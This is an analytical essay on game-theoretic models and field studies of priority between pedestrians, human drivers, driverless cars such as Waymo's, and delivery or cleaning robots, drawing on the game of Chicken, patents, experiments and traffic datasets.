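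Governments could also change the payoffs. In Michieli and Badia's model, cyclists ride out in front of driverless cars because the cars always stop. To counter this, Michieli and Badia consider taking priority away from pedestrians and cyclists and fining those who cross anyway. In the revised game, the only equilibrium is for the cyclist to yield and the car to go.

The fine alone doesn't produce this reversal. In the original game, the cyclist gets 20 points for riding across in front of a car that stops, and 3 when both stop. A 15-point fine would reduce the 20 to 5, which is still better than 3. The reversal happens because the revised game also gives the cyclist 15 points, rather than 3, when both stop, on the grounds that yielding is now the correct behaviour. So the model depends on cyclists coming to value compliance with the new rule for its own sake, and they might not.

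### Why the better predictor can lose

The political scientist Steven Brams showed that being able to predict the other side's move can be a handicap in Chicken, even though it lets a player always choose the best reply. He called this result the paradox of omniscience.

Suppose a car predicts pedestrians perfectly, always chooses its best response, and meets a pedestrian who knows this. If the pedestrian decides to wait, the car will foresee it and go, and the pedestrian will lose 5 seconds. If the pedestrian decides to go, the car will foresee that and yield, and the pedestrian will lose nothing. So the pedestrian goes first every time, even though the car's predictions are perfect.

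*Belief in God* (Brams, 1982) analyzes a game in which a person chooses whether to believe in God and God chooses whether to reveal himself. Brams points out that if the person can predict God's choice perfectly, this is equivalent to God moving first. Likewise, in Chicken, a pedestrian whose decision the car can foresee has in effect already moved, so deciding to go works as well as throwing away the steering wheel does for a driver.

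Foresight is a handicap only in some games. In the belief game, a person with perfect foresight gives God a reason to reveal himself, and both end up better off. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, examines the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and strictly rank the four outcomes. The paradox occurs in only six, including Chicken.

No car predicts perfectly, so people can exploit a car only if its predictions are accurate enough. Brams and Kilgour give a general formula for a player who knows the other side's accuracy. With the payoffs above, a pedestrian who decides to go loses nothing if the car predicts this correctly, and 100 seconds if it doesn't. A pedestrian who waits loses 5 seconds either way. Going is therefore better only if the car is right more than 95% of the time.

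Below that level, better prediction helps the car. At 90% accuracy the pedestrian waits, so the car goes first nine times out of ten and yields needlessly once, losing half a second on average. At 99% accuracy the pedestrian goes, and the better forecasts leave the car much worse off. It yields 99 times in 100 and crashes once, for an average loss of almost 6 seconds.

If a crash is treated, more realistically, as equivalent to losing a million seconds, the car would need to be right more than 99.9995% of the time before anyone should rely on its predictions. The pure paradox is therefore unlikely to threaten real cars. But pedestrians don't need the car to foresee their decision if it can react in time. A fleet that reliably brakes for everyone gives people much the same power as one that predicts their decisions, and they can learn that it brakes reliably by watching the cars.

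Philosophers disagree about whether the predictor can escape the paradox. Brams proposed changing the rules so that players can keep making moves and countermoves after their first choices. *Game theory and omniscience* (Jordan, 2023) argues against him that the paradox can't be resolved in normal games. A crossing seems closer to Brams's version, since a person can step back and a car can slow down and then speed up again. The predictor could also stop adapting. A car that predicted a pedestrian would step out and kept going anyway would win against people who knew its policy, but it would have to run over anyone who didn't know it and stepped out.

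The paradox suggests that priority depends less on accuracy than on which side adapts to the other. A determined pedestrian can change a forecast of their own behavior, but has little effect on one based on how people usually behave at that crossing. A car that acts on the local average and reacts late to individuals is nearly committed to its course, so people have to adapt to it. If the car instead tracks individuals closely and gives way whenever it expects them to go, it will lose priority to anyone bold enough to go first.

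Most cars at Fowler's crosswalk kept going after he took a single step, but they stopped when he darted out. If cars respond this way, cautious pedestrians lose the priority that bold ones keep, although the law gives both the same right of way.

### Software that counts on people to respond

A planner is the part of a car's software that chooses its path. Simple planners forecast where everyone will be and steer around them, as if people would carry on regardless of the car. Others account for how people will respond. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, a 2016 paper by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, describes an influential early example. Its planner assumed that a human driver would make the best reply to the car's movements, which made the car a Stackelberg leader. In simulation, the car would merge in front of a human driver because the planner predicted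 that the driver would slow down. It would also edge backwards at an intersection to encourage the human to go first. The same method can therefore take priority or yield it, depending on the goal engineers set.

Camara and Fox list several later planners that use game theory. One estimates how aggressive the other road user is, and another settles priority by "virtual bargaining". Researchers had tested most of these planners only in simulation.

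*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Yielding* (2023), a Waymo patent application, describes a model that gives each pedestrian two scores. The intent score estimates how likely the person is to want to cross within a short time, and the action score estimates how likely they are to actually cross in that time. Someone who would cross if they had the opportunity, but is unlikely to get one, can have a high intent score and a low action score. The application classes this as yielding if there is a vehicle or another road user to yield to.

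A car with both scores could therefore distinguish people who are giving up a chance to cross from people who never wanted to cross, which it couldn't do from an ordinary driving record.

The application gives the car two options when it predicts that a person wants to cross but will yield. It "can continue along its current path", or, if it determines that "a courteous driver" would probably yield, it can brake and let the person cross. Under the first option, the car takes priority because it expects the person to give way, and its own approach may be the reason they do. Under the second, the car may brake even though it expects the person to wait, depending on how Waymo defines courtesy. Waymo received a patent under the same title in July 2025, according to Trea's *Khaled Refaat*, a listing of one inventor's patents.

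Another Waymo patent, *Pedestrian intent yielding* (Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan, 2024), describes a model that combines the prediction of intent with other information about the pedestrian and the car to produce an "intent yielding score". This is the likelihood that the car should yield because the person wants to cross. A car using such a score could stop for someone predicted to wait. Its behaviour would depend heavily on the examples of proper yielding that engineers used to train it. If those examples came from drivers who rarely stop, the car would presumably rarely stop too.

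A patent isn't evidence that any car on the road works this way. But both documents show that Waymo's engineers have distinguished between wanting to cross and being about to cross, and both are consistent with the company's statement that its cars weigh "signals of pedestrian intent".

### Sequential Chicken

At a real crossing, people and cars have several seconds to watch each other and adjust. Sequential Chicken, which Fox and colleagues introduced in 2018, represents this as a series of small games. Soni and Fox describe it as follows:

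1. The pedestrian and the car approach a collision point at right angles. The model divides each path into boxes and time into turns.
2. On every turn, both sides choose at the same moment between SLOW, which moves them one box, and FAST, which moves them two. They can't steer, signal or stop completely.
3. Slowing down costs time. If both sides are in the last two boxes of their paths at once, each pays a crash penalty, which the model also expresses in seconds. The crash zone is two boxes long so that a FAST move can't jump over it.
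4. The value of any position is the cost each side can expect from there on if both play well. Each pair of moves leads to a new position, so the current turn is a two-by-two game whose payoffs are the values of the four possible next positions.
5. The solution works backwards. The values at the end are known, since somebody has either passed or crashed, and they determine the values one turn earlier, and so on back to the start.

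Suppose that late in the game both sides are three boxes from the collision point. If both go FAST, they land in the crash zone together. If both go SLOW, they are two boxes away, and every next move puts them both in the crash zone. They avoid a crash only if exactly one slows down. Going and yielding are now almost equally dangerous, so in the mixed equilibrium each side slows with a probability of about one half. In the one-shot game the probability of yielding was 95%, because both sides could safely yield at once.

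Further from the collision point, the two sides still have time to settle who yields, and a side that slows early may lose time unnecessarily if the other was about to slow. According to Soni and Fox, the probability of yielding on each turn rises gradually towards one half as the two sides get closer. The chance that a side has yielded by a given point rises towards 1 but never quite reaches it, and the small remaining chance of not yielding makes the threat credible. The contest ends as soon as one side slows and the other doesn't, and the side that is ahead passes first.

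This solution assumes that both sides stand to lose the same amount. Soni and Fox report that when the model includes a stronger and a weaker player, the stronger one becomes less likely to yield while the weaker one is as likely to yield as before, so cars, as the stronger player, win more often.

The one-shot game gives a different answer. If the pedestrian loses 1,000 seconds in a crash and the car still loses only 100, the pedestrian goes 5% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, as before, but the car now goes only 0.5% of the time. Each side's probability of going has to keep the *other* side indifferent between going and yielding, and a pedestrian who fears a crash more is indifferent at a lower chance that the car goes. It seems odd that the car should yield more often because the pedestrian is more afraid, so mixed equilibria are unreliable for predicting which side will lose priority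 when one is much more vulnerable.

### The Lincoln experiment

Earlier experiments on Sequential Chicken used board games, people walking towards each other, and virtual reality. Soni and Fox, at the University of Lincoln in England, were the first to run it on a real driverless vehicle with human subjects, using a small vehicle that carries one passenger. Whenever its path and a pedestrian's were going to conflict, its software worked out the current state of the game and drew a move at random from the equilibrium strategy. It made a new decision every half second, with SLOW meaning half speed. The software treated a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

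The experimenters had to hide pedestrians from the vehicle's navigation system, which would otherwise have treated them as obstacles and made the vehicle yield. A passenger held down a switch to keep the vehicle moving and could cut the power at any moment by letting go. Subjects read in their instructions about this passenger and that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass in front of them, "like a human driver".

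The 27 subjects each made 20 crossings. The recordings gave 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflict states, moments when the two sides were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually won from 57% of these states and the vehicle from 43%. In 26% of the states, the pedestrian slowed immediately.

The 57% win rate partly reflects how the experimenter set up the crossings. After each crossing that the pedestrian won, the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the collision point, and after each one that the pedestrian lost, further away. This produced plenty of close contests, as intended, but it also pushed the results towards an even split, so the figure is a poor guide to who would win at an ordinary crossing.

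Pedestrians hardly ever yielded 4 metres from the collision point, but the share who had yielded rose as they got closer, until almost all had. The model matched this well down to about 1 metre. At shorter distances, it predicted that pedestrians would yield about half the time, but they nearly always did. Few got that close without yielding, so the mismatch affects only a small part of the data.

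The model fitted best when a crash counted as only as bad as a 3-second delay. Taken literally, this means that someone would rather crash than wait 4 seconds. Soni and Fox offer more plausible explanations. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, so a collision would probably not have hurt anyone. The model also counts a near miss as a crash if the person and the vehicle are in the same box, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close. If so, a vehicle might get people to yield by invading their personal space, without endangering them. The experiment can't separate this discomfort from the fear of being hit.

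The walking was also artificial. Subjects had to step on every tile, one foot per tile, which slowed them to between a third and a quarter of their usual speed to suit the slow vehicle, and they could not swerve around it. The vehicle's software kept no record of earlier encounters, and Soni and Fox pooled all the crossings in their analysis. Their results therefore show that people adjusted to the vehicle within an encounter, but not whether anyone was quicker to yield on the twentieth crossing than on the first.

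The passenger made three emergency stops. When Soni and Fox questioned the subjects involved, all of them said they had kept walking to test the passenger, whom they expected to stop the vehicle, and that they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

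## Evidence that people take priority from cautious vehicles

In 2016 Adam Millard-Ball, an assistant professor of environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted that people in whole cities might come to walk in front of driverless cars as confidently as the three Lincoln subjects did. His *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, published online that October and in print in March 2018, uses the game of Chicken to argue that people will take priority from machines.

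In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, Millard-Ball starts from the way people cross now. On most streets they yield to cars even where they have the legal right of way. Few drivers want to hit anyone, but some are drunk or distracted, and a pedestrian can't tell which ones. Human drivers therefore get priority partly because they are unreliable, and a reliable car gives up that advantage. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

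1. A driverless car always yields to someone in its way, provided it has room to brake.
2. People know this, or, as The Register (2016) puts his point, will discover it when they meet the cars.
3. People can tell which cars are driverless, or human drivers have become too rare to matter.
4. People therefore cross whenever they like, including in the middle of a block.

Taken literally, the argument works only if its premises hold almost without exception. If being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds, as before, a one in 200,000 chance of it is enough to keep someone on the kerb. Suppose that driverless cars always stop, that one human driver in 1,000 doesn't, and that pedestrians can't tell them apart. Then it makes sense to step out only if fewer than one car in 200 has a human driver. People plainly take bigger risks in ordinary traffic, so the real threshold must be looser. But the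 third premise matters, and according to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, Millard-Ball concedes that his prediction depends on it.

Millard-Ball describes three possible futures for cities. Under "pedestrian supremacy", people walk into the road at will, cars crawl through the centre or drop their passengers at its edge, and more trips shift to walking and cycling. He writes that, for a passenger, this would be like driving through "unaccompanied five-year-old children", a line quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. In the "regulatory response", cities get traffic moving again with fences, fewer crosswalks and tickets for jaywalkers. According to Scientific American, pedestrians who broke these rules would bear most of the liability for collisions. In the "human driver" future, people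 keep driving because a human driver can still win a game of Chicken against pedestrians. Millard-Ball allows that none of the three may fully prevail.

The first premise was reasonable in 2016. According to TransportXtra, he said that in almost all collisions involving Google's self-driving cars, which preceded Waymo's, a driver had been surprised when the car stopped for a pedestrian and had hit it from behind. The premise doesn't fit the Waymos that drove past Fowler about seven times in ten, and Waymo has since deliberately made its cars more assertive.

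*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises surveys that give some support to the second premise. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents said they would be more inclined to cross in risky situations in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one, and rated the risk as lower. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted driverless cars more were more willing to cross in front of them. Both surveys were online, so they are better evidence of what people believe than of what they would do at the kerb.

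On the third premise, *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) cites field experiments in which drivers following another car reacted differently to an automated car only when they could see that it was automated.

### The freezing robot problem

In Millard-Ball's model, pedestrians step out in front of cautious vehicles because they know the vehicles will yield. A cautious machine can also lose priority by freezing, even when nobody is trying to take priority from it.

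A delivery robot in a busy square might plan its path by assuming only that a person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. Each person could then be anywhere within 1.5 metres after one second, and anywhere within 3 metres after two. If people stand 5 metres apart in a grid, these circles cover the whole square in less than two and a half seconds. Every path then runs through a place where somebody might be, so the robot doesn't move.

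Most planners forecast likely paths instead of every possible one, but this only postpones the problem, because uncertainty still grows with time and a denser crowd leaves less space to allow for it. People get through a crowd because others step aside as they approach. Even a perfect forecast of where each person is heading would not be enough if it left this out, and a robot that waits for a gap to open before it moves may wait a long time.

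In this reverse of the crosswalk problem, the robot's records wouldn't correct the mistake. If the robot predicts that nobody will make way and therefore stops, nobody has to make way, so the records can't show whether people would have let it through.

### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo

Drivers can also take priority from a cautious car by cutting in front of it. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this in 25,906 recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection recorded by Waymo's cars. Each recording lasted about nine seconds and came from a highway or main road. A program picked out the moments when a human driver cut in ahead of either the Waymo or another human-driven vehicle within 75 metres of the Waymo. The researchers measured the gap from the rear of the car cutting in to the front of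 the vehicle behind, at the moment the first car entered the lane.

| | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median slowing of the car behind over the next 2 seconds | 2.42 km/h | 1.42 km/h |

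The number of cut-ins is not very informative, because each recording contains one Waymo and often many other vehicles. The gaps are more informative, and they tended to be shorter ahead of the Waymo. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million times, but the difference is modest. For two cut-ins picked at random, one from each group, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time.

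Drivers were going 37% faster when they cut in ahead of the Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues take this and a larger difference in speed between the two cars as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to accommodate them. But they calculate that difference by subtracting the speed of the car behind from the speed of the car cutting in, and the median was positive, so the typical driver was pulling away from the Waymo. A growing gap of seven or eight metres requires less adjustment from the car behind than a shrinking one. The Waymo's extra slowing was also slight, at about 1 km/h.

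The tightest gaps, under 5 metres, were rarer ahead of the Waymo. One might expect more of these too if drivers were simply taking advantage of a car that always brakes. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo slows reliably enough that such small gaps don't last.

Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps overall. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo, taking spaces they wouldn't take in front of a person who might speed up or honk. Or they may have learned, correctly, that it brakes smoothly, in which case a shorter gap is no more dangerous than a longer one in front of a human driver. Chung and colleagues also cite an analysis of two other driving datasets in which people left shorter time gaps when following an automated car. This fits the second explanation somewhat better. Following a car closely doesn't put a driver ahead of it, so trust in its driving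 seems a likelier reason than a wish to go first.

It is also possible that drivers treat the two kinds of car alike, and that the difference comes from which gaps are available. A Waymo that leaves more space in front of it lets drivers enter at places and speeds where a human-driven car would have left no opening. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that comparing vehicles up to 75 metres apart may mix different traffic densities. Matching for speed solves only part of the problem. A better test would also count the gaps that drivers saw but did not take.

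Some of the measurements are also hard to reconcile. The median smallest separation during the manoeuvre is 12.10 metres ahead of the Waymo, which is larger than the median gap on entry. That can't happen if the smallest separation is measured over the whole manoeuvre, as Alhuraish and colleagues define it.

The recordings are also old, from 2021 or earlier. Alhuraish and colleagues give no dates, but Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021. At best, the study shows how people behaved around Waymo's earlier, more deferential cars.

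Chung and colleagues got a rather different result from the same dataset. They sorted 7,636 lane changes into "cooperative" and "defective" (roughly, gentle and pushy) by features such as how quickly and sharply the driver moved over. By their counts, human drivers were pushy in 38.6% of lane changes ahead of a Waymo and 43.1% of those ahead of another human. A driver can enter a short gap gently, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but this one makes it harder to say that people bully Waymos.

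The same analysis casts doubt on Millard-Ball's use of the game of Chicken. Chung and colleagues estimated how much each side valued each outcome in 1,706 lane changes by a human ahead of a Waymo. The human's payoffs fitted the pattern that defines Chicken in only two cases, and the Waymo's in two. The payoffs are inferred from behaviour and don't measure delay or danger directly, and Chung and colleagues warn that inaccuracies in the dataset make their method more important than their findings. Still, most lane changes may involve no real contest, since both vehicles can adjust slightly and carry on.

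If many drivers did exploit cautious cars, they would delay other people on the road. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models human drivers who cut in at short range because they expect an automated car to give way. In the model, the automated cars brake hard, the cars behind them brake too, and a jam can form even in light traffic.

### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

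It is hard to tell from traffic recordings whether drivers are exploiting a cautious car or justifiably believe it will brake, because nobody asked them what they expected. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked people what they expected in games played for small sums of money. In their version of Chicken, cooperating corresponds to yielding. If both players cooperate, they get 70 points each. If only one cooperates, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither does, both get nothing.

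The experiment had 204 participants, who each played once, against either another person or an AI system. The AI cooperated as often as human players had. About as many people expected cooperation from the AI (70%) as from a human (67%), yet only 56% cooperated with the AI, compared with 69% with a human. Among those who expected the other side to cooperate, 57% cooperated with the AI and 73% with a human. People therefore yielded less to the AI even though they didn't expect it to yield more, which points to exploitation rather than a different belief about what the AI would do.

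The result for Chicken is only just significant. Karpus and colleagues got a p-value of 0.025 with a one-sided test, which can detect only lower cooperation with AI. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual limit. The difference was much larger in their Trust game, where the second player knows that the first has cooperated and can either return the favour or take everything. In that game, 75% returned the favour to a human but only 34% to an AI. In a fourth game, the Stag Hunt, players earn less if they let down a cooperative partner, and people cooperated about equally with humans and AI. They seem to have wanted the extra money and weren't simply trying to beat a machine.

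It is unclear how far these results apply to roads. In the Chicken game above, the worst result is earning nothing, so refusing to yield earns more on average whenever the other side is over 40% likely to yield. A pedestrian needs to be far surer that a moving car will yield. Also, nobody received the AI's points, whereas a driverless taxi may have a passenger who wants to get home. The games are therefore better evidence of people's scruples than of the risks they would take.

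People's scruples about exploiting AI may also vary between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games, though not Chicken, with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 66% of second players returned a human's cooperation and 56% returned an AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates with humans and AI were almost identical. The researchers estimated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw, so some exploitation may exist in Japan too. There is better evidence that people exploit AI less in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game. Japanese players who had taken advantage of an AI also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

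### Learning to get past an assertive car

People in those experiments encountered a machine only once, but people who share a road with driverless cars encounter them repeatedly and can learn what behavior the cars will yield to. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated car that was not at all cautious.

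The car used the kind of planner that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2016, and its goal was to slow the human driver down without a collision. It treated every encounter as new, so it always predicted the same reaction. Each participant encountered the car 36 times, split evenly between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout, and earned points for making progress and avoiding crashes.

Forty-five of the participants took part online, where they watched an animation of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Across the three settings, they passed the car significantly more often in the last round than in the first (p < 0.001 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, comparing each person's choices in the two rounds). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection. It wasn't significant at the roundabout (p = 0.248), because people rarely yielded there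 even at the start. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that participants already saw themselves as having the right of way there. If so, a clear sense of one's rights may protect people from an assertive machine better than experience does, though nobody tested that directly.

Another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In all three settings, they got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. Growing skill at the simulator could have explained part of this, so Sagheb and colleagues had first made them practise without the driverless car until they reached expert scores.

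People seem to have learned the opposite of deference here. At first the car got them to yield by moving into their way, but with practice they learned to ignore it or steer around it, probably because it never fully committed to the move. It still had to avoid collisions, so people who tested it could learn where it would give way. They also lost only points for a mistake, which must have made testing more attractive than it would be on a real road.

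Sagheb and colleagues then built machines that took people's learning into account. One was a drone that crossed the path of 11 people as they carried blocks across a room. With the older kind of planner, the drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The new planner was rewarded for keeping people unsure of the drone's aims, and in practice it switched at random between backing off early and late. Over 25 encounters with each planner, the drone spent significantly less time reversing with the new one. With the older planner, it seemed to reverse more as people got used to it, but the increase between the first eight encounters and the last eight was not significant (p = 0.09).

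In the other test, 20 drivers met each of three versions of the simulated car 60 times. One version used the older planner, another added random noise to that planner's movements, and the third planned ahead for how the driver would adapt. Only the third kept its influence on drivers. After 30 encounters at the intersection, it was still crossing in front of people, and it had fewer collisions there than the other two. Drivers rated it the least predictable and said they had changed their own driving the most in response to it. Random noise alone did not achieve this, so the benefit came from modelling how people learn.

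How well people's resistance works therefore depends on what the machine's designers know about it. A car that assumes people always react the same way can lose priority to anyone attentive, while one that models how people learn can keep it. Both results come from single laboratory sessions, with one person and one machine at a time. Sagheb and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear how well the method would work with several people at once, which is normal on a street.

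### A loop that runs the other way

In the erosion claim, a machine takes priority (link 2) and people respond by yielding (link 3). The simulator experiments directly contradict link 3, because people came to yield less to a machine that kept taking priority. In Millard-Ball's account, both links are reversed. Cars predict that people will step out, so the cars give way, and people respond by going first. The Waymo recordings are consistent with this account but don't establish it, because drivers may only have been using the space the cars left.

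Training (link 4) could reinforce this habit as easily as the opposite one. Waymo's dataset is meant to help researchers forecast how road users will move, and a model trained on it would learn to predict short cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners allow at least 2 extra metres for them. A car that did so would leave more room in front of it. If more drivers used that room to cut in, the forecast would have helped to fulfil itself, and the car would give way more often. The next set of recordings could then seem to justify an even larger allowance.

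None of these studies followed the same people for months or checked whether they began to treat human drivers differently, so they don't show whether the habit lasts (link 5). Waymo's switch to a more assertive driving style could show whether it does. Drivers who had been exploiting its caution should now leave its cars more room, unless the habit has stuck, in which case they will keep cutting in as closely as before.

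## Evidence that people give way to machines

Pedestrians mostly get out of the way of delivery robots on the pavement, although drivers may squeeze in ahead of a cautious Waymo. The fullest evidence comes from Seoul, where Cheon and Shin followed robots on foot for a week in each of two districts (*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, 2025). One was a business district that draws about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, and the other was a quieter area of offices and new housing on the edge of the city. Cheon and Shin chose districts where robots had worked for more than a year, hoping to see settled behaviour rather than curiosity about a new machine.

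People consistently gave way to the robots, typically by stepping aside, slowing down or changing direction, and the robots rarely moved aside for them. If someone stood in its path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." Cheon and Shin use the term "robot privilege" for the tacit expectation that people will yield to robots and not the other way round.

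The robots could go around obstacles. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026), a longer account of the same fieldwork, describes a robot that honked repeatedly at a person who was handing out leaflets and absorbed in a phone, but silently went around a barking dog. Robots also went silently around boxes, signs and other robots. Presumably the designers reasoned that people can move if asked and boxes can't. This is reasonable, but a person who steps aside when honked at never learns whether the robot would have gone around them, and the company may not learn it either. Any records it keeps would show a honk followed by a clear path, much as a car's records show a person waiting at the kerb.

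Cheon and Shin describe the findings in their first paper as partial, because its purpose is to explain their method of walking alongside robots. Their longer paper draws on more than 120 hours of fieldwork. Neither paper counts how often people and robots yielded to each other, and since the fieldwork began after the robots had become familiar, it can't show whether people yielded less at first.

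South Korea's transport ministry had exempted the robots from road traffic rules for two years, so people may behave differently around robots where the ordinary rules apply. Employees of the robot companies also followed at a distance, dressed to blend in, with controllers for changing a robot's route or speed. When a robot appeared to hold its course, an employee may sometimes have made that choice.

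### Moving before the robot arrives

Stepping aside for a horn is yielding in a single encounter, while deference is a habit. The best evidence of deference comes from people who work on these streets. One delivery driver, who knew that two robots came through together at lunchtime, made room without waiting for a horn. "That's when I move my cart aside for a moment," the driver told Cheon and Shin. A leaflet distributor contrasted robots with people: "That thing only goes straight. People go around."

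Both remarks are consistent with people yielding because they expect to have to, but also with people yielding out of goodwill. Workers who saw the robots every day called them *giteukhada*, roughly "admirable", a word older Koreans often use to praise someone younger, such as a child who has run an errand. A person can move a cart for a robot as a courtesy, like holding a door, and the driver's remark doesn't rule that out.

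Many people in Seoul didn't defer to the robots. In the business district, pedestrians looking at their phones nearly collided with the knee-high machines. In the quieter district, some people blocked the robots for fun, and others opened the lids of parked ones. The robots also lost time. They kept stopping and honking in the lunchtime crowds, and one shopkeeper said that a robot blocked by a parked bicycle just waited until someone moved it. The robots gave way by stopping rather than by moving aside as people did, so any count of who yielded would depend on whether stopping is included.

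### Accommodation work

Similar behaviour was seen earlier in Britain. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) recorded about 12 hours of video of Starship delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton. The robots have six wheels, stand knee-high and weigh about 35 kilograms. Most people paid them little attention but kept making small adjustments for them. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Someone caught between a robot and another post turned sideways and lifted their bag. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone.

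Pelikan and colleagues call this accommodation work, the mundane effort people make to let a robot get through. They add that accommodation doesn't imply acceptance. In one clip, a window cleaner stopped working to make room for a robot. When the robot seemed to slow down, the cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick.

People make the same kind of effort indoors. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth recorded six hours of video around two floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. One robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The people on either side stepped apart to let it through, but it stopped, turned its wheel one way and then the other, and finally went around them, which made a third person move too. Outside the toilets, a couple had to grab their bags when a robot started to drive between them and their luggage.

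In another clip, a robot stopped directly in front of a mother and child. As they set off around it, the robot started moving again into their new path, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past in time. When a machine stops, people can't tell whether it is giving way to them or is stuck, which Brown and colleagues call the "halting problem".

This episode complicates the distinction between cautious and assertive machines. The robot stopped, as a cautious one would, but people still did all the adjusting because they couldn't tell what the stop meant. This can happen without any forecast that people will yield. A robot that moves erratically can make people give up as much room as one designed to take priority.

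Crowds, however, did not give way. Passengers coming off a plane trapped a robot at the gate until a supervisor drove it away, much as the crowd at the three-way stop held up a Waymo.

Brown and colleagues chose 40 clips for close study because something in each seemed noteworthy. They did not attempt a quantitative evaluation, so the clips can't show how often people moved. The clips are also poor evidence of a habit, since airport passengers mostly meet a given robot only once. But they show that people will make room for a machine without having learned to do so from earlier encounters with it.

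### Why people step aside

Novelty explains little about why people gave way in Seoul, where the robots had been around for more than a year, or in Britain, where most people scarcely looked at them. It could explain more at the airport. Fear also seems a weak explanation on pavements, because people in Seoul freely touched the robots and fiddled with their antennas, and a British pedestrian grabbed one by the antenna while walking past. Fear may matter more when a chest-high cleaning machine is heading for someone's luggage.

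Much of the behaviour looks like ordinary obstacle avoidance. On a narrow pavement, two people would also fall into single file for a pushchair or a stack of boxes. None of these studies made the fair comparison, which would be with a person pushing a trolley of the same size at the same speed. If pedestrians moved just as often for the trolley, the robot would cause them little extra inconvenience. But the person with the trolley would sometimes move for them, and the robots in Seoul rarely did.

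Some people give way to robots out of courtesy. In Britain, Pelikan and colleagues saw passers-by interrupt their journeys to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a waiting robot. The robot wasn't blocking them, so they had nothing to gain. Courtesy also varies with the time of day. Office workers in Seoul often saw the robots as a nuisance on the way to lunch, but some patted them on the way back.

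Stepping aside for a machine is deference only if the person expects the machine not to make way. The Seoul workers' remarks are the most direct evidence of this expectation, but they are ambiguous. The airport passengers had little chance to form it, yet they stepped aside in much the same way, so stepping aside alone doesn't establish deference.

### The few counts there are

*Navigating Shared Space* examined how pedestrians adjusted to Serve Robotics' delivery robots in West Hollywood, as groundwork for a larger study. The researcher recorded how often people swerved or stopped, how far they strayed from their original path, and how close they let a robot come before changing course. Determining who yields would also require the same measurements for the robots.

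*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares how pedestrians respond to automated and human-driven cars. The researchers used Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 eleven-second driving recordings from six American cities, and selected dangerous encounters in which the paths of a pedestrian and a vehicle crossed. They trained one model to imitate pedestrians facing the automated car that made the recordings, and another to imitate pedestrians facing human-driven cars. In the encounters these models generated, pedestrians gave way in 46% of avoidance events with an automated car and 37% of those with a human-driven one. They also reacted faster to the automated car and crossed more slowly in front of it.

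This is the direction the erosion claim would predict, but the percentages describe simulated pedestrians. The models learned from real encounters, and simulating more encounters can't correct for anything unusual about those. People may also have slowed down because they couldn't tell what the car would do. Pu and colleagues cite observational studies in which pedestrians hesitated around automated vehicles for this reason. If so, people might yield less as they got used to the vehicles, rather than forming a habit of yielding.

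Danger is a much stronger explanation for yielding near a car than on a pavement. In another modelling study, *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), pedestrians yielded more than 60% of the time when a vehicle was less than 5 metres away and moving faster than 2.5 metres per second, a gentle cycling pace. They were also more likely to yield if it was accelerating at close range. If automated and human-driven cars tend to approach at different speeds or distances, that could account for some or all of a nine-point gap, regardless of what pedestrians think about who or what is driving.

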